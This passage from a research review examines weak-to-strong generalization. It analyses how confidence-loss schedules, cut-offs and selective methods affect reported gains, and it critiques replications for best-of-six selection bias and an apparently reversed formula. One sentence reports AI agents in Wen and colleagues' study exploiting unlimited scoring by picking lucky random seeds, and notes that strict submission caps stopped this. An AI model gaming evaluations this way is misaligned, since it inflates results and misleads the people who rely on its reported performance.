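Here s is the fraction of training completed, H is the average entropy, C is the cross-entropy to the weak labels, and T is a temperature that controls how sharply the weight responds to the difference between H and C. The first factor rises linearly over the first 10% of training, so the weight depends on training time as well as confidence. T falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over the same period.

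Cao and colleagues wanted the loss to reinforce confident predictions, especially those that contradict the weak labels, but the formula mostly reinforces agreement with those labels. With two possible answers and T at 0.1, a student that gives the weak label a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.94 after the ramp. If it gives the weak label a probability of 0.2, its entropy is the same, but the weight is almost zero. The low weight avoids most lock-in but does little to protect the student's corrections.

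Adding the confidence term still helped on videos unlike the training data, raising the correlation between predicted and human quality rankings from 0.641 to 0.663 for one student and from 0.628 to 0.648 for another. The correlation barely changed on familiar kinds of video. The baseline had no confidence term, so the comparison does not show whether the adaptive weight was better than a fixed one.

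### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier learns from the strong model's attempts at a separate set of science questions, ARC, checked against the correct answers. For example, it gives 99.6% to a question about which disease results from unregulated cell division, with the proposed answer "cancer". It gives 13.4% to a question about what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain, with the proposed answer "acid snow".

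If the classifier's estimated probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer alone. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the batch. The mixing weight is therefore in effect either 1 or 0. The classifier trains alongside the student, so if it starts out uncertain, its estimates begin below 0.8 and the student doesn't train on its own answers until they rise, much as in FixMatch.

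The table gives the PGR of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with two supervisors, on science questions (SciQ) and two kinds of reading comprehension (BoolQ and CosmosQA).

| Supervisor and task | Weak labels only | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | −8% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 3% | 35% |
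| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 60% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 9% | 45% |

The selective method did best in all six cases. The adaptive weight from Guo and colleagues did worse than training on weak labels alone in four of them, so its small gains on images did not carry over reliably to text. The experiments used OpenAI's released code with its default settings, so the "fixed" weight may have started with that code's short warm-up.

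However, the selective method also had correct labels for ARC, which account for much of its advantage. In a test with the Qwen supervisor, the student trained alongside the classifier but ignored its estimates and used only weak labels. PGR still rose to 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. These increases were about three-quarters, two-thirds and one-third of the full method's gain over weak labels alone. Choosing between labels and adjusting the weak ones produced the rest.

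### When confidence stops tracking correctness

Confidence can protect a student against lock-in only if the student is less confident when it is wrong. But self-training reinforces right and wrong answers alike, and *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (2024) notes that the gap between confidence and accuracy usually grows steadily as self-training continues. Confidence may therefore become a worse guide to which labels to trust as the student relies on it.

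Sumit and colleagues separate two ways this can happen. A model can become too confident overall, or it can get worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. In their self-training experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.4%. The drop in accuracy was among the most confident answers, the ones a cut-off would admit. In a single run, training only on the more confident half of the answers made overconfidence worse.

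Rescaling the model's outputs after each round to match the average uncertainty of a calibrated starting model could largely correct its overall confidence without new labels. This could stop a fixed cut-off from admitting more answers merely because confidence had risen. But on a yes/no task, rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a confident wrong answer would still be admitted before a less confident correct one.

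FixMatch's delay also depends on the model starting out unsure, but pretrained models are often confident from the start. Before any self-training, Qwen3-1.7B had an average confidence of 96% on the test questions but an accuracy of only 57%. On 283 of the 600 questions, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.9999%, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have admitted all of these at the first step. A new classification head that starts at 0.5, like the one in OpenAI's released code, would restore some of the delay.

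In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) found a similar problem in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. With a strong pretrained model, 98% of pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 53% for an older network. A cut-off that adapted to the model's average confidence then accepted almost every pixel. Tarubinga's own adaptive rule limited this, but it scored 82.3 on a standard benchmark, compared with 87.4 for a strict cut-off of 0.95.

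Checking whether confident answers are right requires correct labels that the model has not trained on. On another dataset, Tarubinga found that the confident predictions appeared 98.4% accurate when measured on training images but were only 89.3% accurate on held-out ones.

FixMatch has two defences besides its cut-off: every batch includes correctly labelled images, and the network must learn to give a heavily distorted copy of an image the same label it gave the image itself. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. A cut-off added to the confidence loss would have neither defence. Guo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues compute their weights only from the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, so these weights have no independent check on correctness either.

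The selective method has such a check, but it may not transfer to a new task. A classifier trained on ARC scored a question the model could answer above one it could not 89% of the time on SciQ, but only 48% of the time on the GSM8K mathematics problems, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier's mistakes could also do more harm than a fixed weight of 0.5, because the student's own answer then replaces the weak label entirely.

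The supervisor's confidence is another possible signal. A fixed mixing weight already uses it through the flip point, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tests a loss that switches according to it. But supervisors can be confidently wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model to supervise a 13-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions. Training on the supervisor's most confident labels gave 75.1% accuracy, hardly better than the 74.7% from labels chosen at random.

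Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct. Selecting labels this way raised the student's accuracy to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. This approach also needs correct labels from a related dataset, and its predictions got worse when the format of the task changed.

### The settings that replace the ramp

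FixMatch replaces the ramp's length with a confidence cut-off, and the choice of cut-off still affects the result. The table shows results for four cut-offs on CIFAR-10, using one set of 250 labelled images.

| Cut-off | Predictions admitted at the end | Admitted predictions that were wrong | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
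| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

A higher cut-off lets through fewer wrong labels but discards more images, and the best value can change with the task. For ImageNet, Sohn and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.7 and raised the constant weight on unlabelled images from 1 to 10.

The adaptive weight in *Vision Superalignment* has a temperature that controls how strongly it responds to the student's confidence. Accuracy varied less across temperatures from 0.1 to 8 than across fixed mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. This may be weak evidence of robustness, since a high temperature pushes every weight towards 0.5 and several of the temperatures may have produced nearly the same weights.

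The selective method needs a cut-off for its classifier and a labelled dataset to train it on. Replacing that dataset, ARC, with either of two others changed the student's accuracy by less than one percentage point on SciQ and BoolQ. The cut-off was 0.8 in every experiment, so its influence is unclear. The video-quality method still needs a ramp length and adds a starting and a final temperature.

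## How far reported gains depend on the schedule

The largest published gain from the confidence loss comes from a single recipe, and researchers using other schedules have reported much smaller gains. But the later experiments also used smaller students and different tasks, and only one of them compared several ramps, so the schedule is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

### The original result

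Burns and colleagues obtained that gain, a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, with their smallest supervisor and largest student. In the paper's introduction, GPT-4 with a "GPT-2-level" supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap with ordinary fine-tuning and nearly 80% with the confidence loss, a gain of about 30 points rather than 55.

In these experiments, the largest students also had a higher final weight (0.75 instead of 0.5), so their larger benefit could come from their size, the weight, or both. Training the largest student at 0.5 and a smaller one at 0.75 would help separate these explanations, but Burns and colleagues describe only one schedule for each group. Every student had the same 20% ramp, so it's also unclear whether a student that used its own labels at full weight from the first step would have done much worse or about as well.

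Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked results against correct labels during development, so they may also have arrived at a recipe that happened to suit their test data. They limited this risk by tuning settings only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, so lucky settings are unlikely to explain a gain of 55 points. This precaution may even have made the result too low, because the schedule for GPT-4 came from experience with smaller models and a different one might have suited it better.

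Burns and colleagues also selected among methods. Besides the confidence loss, they tried about a dozen approaches, including stronger weight decay, low-rank updates, averaging a model's parameters over training, and losses designed for noisy labels. Most gave little or no benefit, though they didn't tune each one fully. The confidence loss first showed promise in quick experiments that trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. It was their best method for the language tasks, but on chess puzzles they got the best results by passing labels up through models of intermediate size, and on chat preferences by first fine-tuning the models on the text without labels.

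### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the loss on openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student trained for three epochs with an effective batch size of 32 and a mixing weight of 0.5. EleutherAI doesn't mention a ramp in its post on the experiments. If there was none, the student's own labels made up half of the target from the first step.

The experiments covered 25 datasets, but supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on four of them. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21. EleutherAI's one-sided tests of the difference gave p = .135 (paired t-test) and p = .079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). Neither result is strong evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

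The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, a result at least this good would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests give weaker evidence because they account for the size of each difference, and the differences must have been fairly large on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse. When all 21 differences are ranked from smallest to largest, a Wilcoxon p-value of .079 implies an average rank of about 15 for those five, compared with 11 overall. The confidence loss therefore seems to have helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. Occasional lock-in could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary differences between tasks.

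EleutherAI also tried two other modified losses. One penalised uncertain predictions directly, and the other trained the student only on examples where it was unsure. Neither showed signs of consistent improvement. Testing three losses makes the best one more likely to look good by chance, which weakens the evidence further.

EleutherAI's metric, ROC AUC, may have hidden part of the effect. ROC AUC is the probability that a student scores a random class 1 example above a random class 0 example. It depends only on how the student ranks examples, so using a balanced threshold to correct a bias towards one class would raise accuracy without changing the AUC.

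EleutherAI argues that the loss should have little effect on models of this size in any case. Assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, it estimates that Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. In the original experiments, the loss made little difference to students of that size. The estimate is rough because a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text would be closer to GPT-4 than the rule implies. Still, the replication is consistent with the original results for small students and doesn't test the headline result for the largest student.

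EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, no schedule could have improved the results by much.

### A sweep of six schedules

Among these studies, only *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues) reports trying several schedules. The researchers tried every combination of two final weights and three ramp lengths, and reported only the best of the six results for each pair of models.

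The table below compares that best result with ordinary cross-entropy. CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF contain human or AI preferences between chatbot replies, Amazon Polarity contains product reviews, and ImageNet contains photographs.

| Dataset | Pairs of models | Pairs where the loss helped | Range of changes in accuracy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | 1 | −0.38 to +0.63 points | −0.08 |
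| HH-RLHF | 6 | 6 | +0.04 to +1.70 points | +0.60 |
| Amazon Polarity | 3 | 3 | +0.30 to +0.60 points | +0.47 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1 | −0.01 to +1.38 points | +0.69 |

The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy in 11 of the 17 pairings, with a median change of 0.15 points. Its largest gain came when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on HH-RLHF, where accuracy rose from 66.03% to 67.73%. But Qwen-7B, half the size of Qwen-14B, reached 68.45% with the same supervisor and ordinary cross-entropy. Qwen-14B's baseline was unusually poor, and the confidence loss made up only part of the shortfall.

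On ImageNet, the researchers used AlexNet to supervise a classifier built on a strong vision model, as Burns and colleagues had done. With ordinary training, the student reached 66.68% accuracy, compared with 64.2% in the original experiment. The 2.5-point difference between these baselines is larger than the 1.38 points that the confidence loss added, so training details unrelated to the loss can evidently affect accuracy more than the loss does.

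### What choosing the best of six does

Comparing the best of six runs with the confidence loss to a single run without it favors the loss even if it has no effect. If accuracy varied only by chance, whatever the schedule, all seven runs would be draws from the same distribution, and the highest accuracy would come from a run with the loss six times out of seven, or 86% of the time.

The best of several runs also tends to be well above average. The next table gives the expected advantage in standard deviations across runs, assuming independent, normally distributed results. It includes the two rival losses that the researchers tuned, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE) and symmetric cross-entropy (SL). CACE uses reverse cross-entropy where the supervisor is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere. SL adds the two with fixed weights.

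| Loss | Settings tried | Expected advantage from luck | Chance of beating one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| CACE | 4 | 1.03 | 80% |
| SL | 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| Confidence loss | 6 | 1.27 | 86% |

With an 86% chance of winning each pairing, a useless loss would win 14 or 15 of the 17. The chance is lower if the six runs resemble one another more than they resemble the ordinary run, which is plausible because they share a loss. If all six gave identical results, the chance would be 50%, which gives 8 or 9 wins. The reported 11 wins fall between these figures, so the overall count is not evidence that the loss helps on average.

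Luck could also account for many of the gains. If two equally good students give different answers to 10% of the 4,000 test questions in HH-RLHF, their scores will typically differ by 0.5 points by chance. The best of six such students would beat an average one by about 0.45 points. Four of the six gains on HH-RLHF are smaller than this, while the two with Qwen-14B as the student are clearly larger, at 1.30 and 1.70 points.

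Those two gains may come from noisier measurements than the others. The paper describes using at least three random seeds for its experiments, but all 30 accuracies for Qwen models on the two preference datasets match a whole number of correct answers out of 4,000. After rounding, averages over three runs would do this only about half the time, so all 30 would be very unlikely to match if they were such averages. They may instead be medians or results from single runs.

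The pairings where the confidence loss did worse are more informative, because if the best of six schedules fell short of ordinary cross-entropy, the other five did too. This happened in five of the six pairings on CAI-Harmless, so changing the ramp or the final weight within this range would not have closed the gap there. The shortfalls were small, at 0.05 to 0.38 points, but so many should be rare when only the confidence loss gets six attempts.

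Luck also doesn't explain why the rival losses outperformed the confidence loss. CACE beat it in 16 of the 17 pairings, even though CACE had fewer settings to choose from. SL beat it in 14 and tied in two.

The researchers conclude that the confidence loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up, while competing methods are more robust and easier to tune. This suggests that the six schedules gave noticeably different results, but the paper's tables don't show how different, or which schedule was best. The further apart the results were, the more the printed gains overstate what someone could expect from a schedule chosen in advance. Nobody could pick the best of the six without correct labels, so their average would be a better guide to the method's value.

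Researchers can select results much more heavily when they can score them on demand. Wen and colleagues let their AI agents submit unlimited predictions for scoring against correct labels, and some agents exploited this by repeatedly picking lucky random seeds. Capping submissions stopped such exploits only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### A formula that reverses the schedule

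The sweep has a further complication. Its formula for the confidence loss is

L = β · CE(f, p) + (1 − β) · CE(f, z)

where p is the weak label and z is the student's own label, as before. The paper then describes β as rising from 0 to a maximum of 0.5 or 0.75. But β is the share of the weak label, so the mixing weight α is 1 − β. Read literally, the student would train entirely on its own labels at first, and the mixing weight would fall from 1 to 0.5 or 0.25.

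This would remove the protection of a warm-up. The researchers start most of their students with a randomly initialised classification layer, so the labels these students first produce would be close to random. With a maximum β of 0.5, the mixing weight would never drop below 0.5, and throughout training the student could keep disagreeing with any supervisor that was less than fully certain. With a maximum of 0.75, a weak label of 0.20 would outweigh the student's own label only after 83% of the ramp, when the mixing weight fell below the flip point of 0.375.

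A notation error is the most likely explanation. The paper says that it follows the original method, and its students reached accuracies of 93% to 97% on CAI-Harmless and Amazon Polarity, which would be surprising if the weak labels had little influence early in training. However, shared parameters might have allowed the students to recover as the weak labels gained influence, so the accuracies don't rule out the formula as printed. If the formula is right, the sweep tested six schedules that run in the opposite direction from the published recipe.

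The paper also describes the threshold as a test of confidence, in which a prediction becomes a hard label only if it exceeds the threshold. In the original method, the threshold decides only whether the hard label is 0 or 1. Under the paper's description, the half of each batch below the threshold would keep unrounded predictions as labels, which contribute no gradient if the code treats them as constants. The model's own labels would then push its predictions only towards class 1.

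### The same schedule with different supervisors

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows how much Qwen-14B's results can vary under the same schedule when only the supervisor changes, from GPT-2 to the stronger Qwen-1.8B.

On the reading-comprehension task BoolQ, the confidence loss lowered PGR by 15 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and raised it by 15 points with Qwen-1.8B. GPT-2 answered 64.9% of the questions correctly. Its student reached 65.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 62.2% with the confidence loss, which is worse than GPT-2 itself. Qwen-1.8B answered 78.9% correctly, and the confidence loss raised its student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

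A different schedule might have suited the weaker supervisor better. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student barely improved on GPT-2, which suggests that its own labels were little better than GPT-2's. A later start or a lower final weight would have limited the influence of the student's labels. But neither change would have made them more accurate, so it might only have brought the student back to its baseline.

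On the science questions in SciQ, the confidence loss raised PGR by 15 points with either supervisor, but accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points with GPT-2 and by only 1.4 with Qwen-1.8B, which was much closer to the ceiling. If the test set has 1,000 questions, as in the sweep of six schedules, the smaller gain is 14 more correct answers.

The researchers also tested the product loss. Averaged over the two supervisors and three tasks, PGR was 26% with ordinary fine-tuning, 32% with the confidence loss and 33% with the product loss. The product loss in OpenAI's released code has no working warm-up. If the researchers used that version, a loss with no schedule did as well as the confidence loss did with one. Most of the product loss's advantage over the confidence loss came from CosmosQA with the stronger supervisor, where PGR was 36% with the product loss and 21% with the confidence loss.

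This result is some evidence against the view that the confidence loss works mainly by making disagreements last, since the product loss tends to let them fade. Burns and colleagues had found the product loss much less effective in their preliminary experiments. Sustained disagreement may be more valuable for larger students, which know more things their supervisors don't, but six comparisons are too few to establish this.

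### Comparing the studies

The next table compares these results and also includes Yao and colleagues' test with a constant weight of 0.2. Changes are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, in points of PGR or accuracy as marked.

| Study | Supervisor and student | Final weight | Ramp | Batch size | Change with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Smallest and largest models in the GPT-4 family | 0.75 | First 20% | 32 | Median PGR up about 55 |
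| Burns and colleagues | Various, with smaller students | 0.5 | First 20% | 32 | PGR slightly lower |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | None mentioned | 32 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 and Qwen-14B | 0.5 | Code default | 32 | PGR +15, −15 and +6 on three tasks |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B | 0.5 | Code default | 32 | PGR +15, +15 and 0 on the same tasks |
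| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | GPT-2 and Qwen pairs, chat preferences | 0.5 or 0.75 | First 20%, 50% or 100% | 16 | Accuracy −0.38 to +1.70, best of six |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | Qwen pairs, product reviews | 0.5 or 0.75 | First 20%, 50% or 100% | 32 | Accuracy +0.30 to +0.60, best of six |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 models | 0.2 | None | 16 | Modest improvement |

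No two rows in the table differ only in their schedule. The original recipe has the largest gain and the highest fixed final weight, but it has by far the largest student. Its smaller students used the same ramp with a lower final weight and gained nothing, which either their size or the lower weight could explain. The studies also initialised their classifiers differently and used different measures of success, and some don't report the full schedule. Cui and colleagues' mixed results aren't in the table because their paper gives neither the final weight nor the length of the ramp.

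There is clearer evidence that the gains depend on the task. The sweep used the same six pairs of models on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, with the same batch size, amount of training data and choice of schedules. The confidence loss helped in one pair on CAI-Harmless and in all six on HH-RLHF. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning already reached 93% to 96% accuracy on CAI-Harmless, compared with 66% to 68% on HH-RLHF. When most weak labels are right, a student that disagrees with them has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

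Student size seems to matter too, though less consistently. On HH-RLHF, the gains were at most 0.15 points for GPT-2 students, 0.35 for Qwen-7B, and 1.30 and 1.70 for Qwen-14B. This resembles the original finding that large students benefit most. But on CAI-Harmless, Qwen-14B had the two worst results of all, so a larger student doesn't guarantee a gain.

Even with the best of six settings for each pair, the confidence loss never added more than 1.70 points of accuracy in the sweep. A better choice among common ramps and final weights is therefore unlikely to turn a small gain into a large one at these sizes and on these tasks. This rough limit doesn't apply to schedules outside the sweep's range, such as those with a long initial hold, and it assumes the printed formula is a mistake.

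The evidence also doesn't cover GPT-4, the student behind the headline result. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, even a 14-billion-parameter student has only about 1/20,000 of GPT-4's training compute. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the original recipe at GPT-4's scale, with any schedule.
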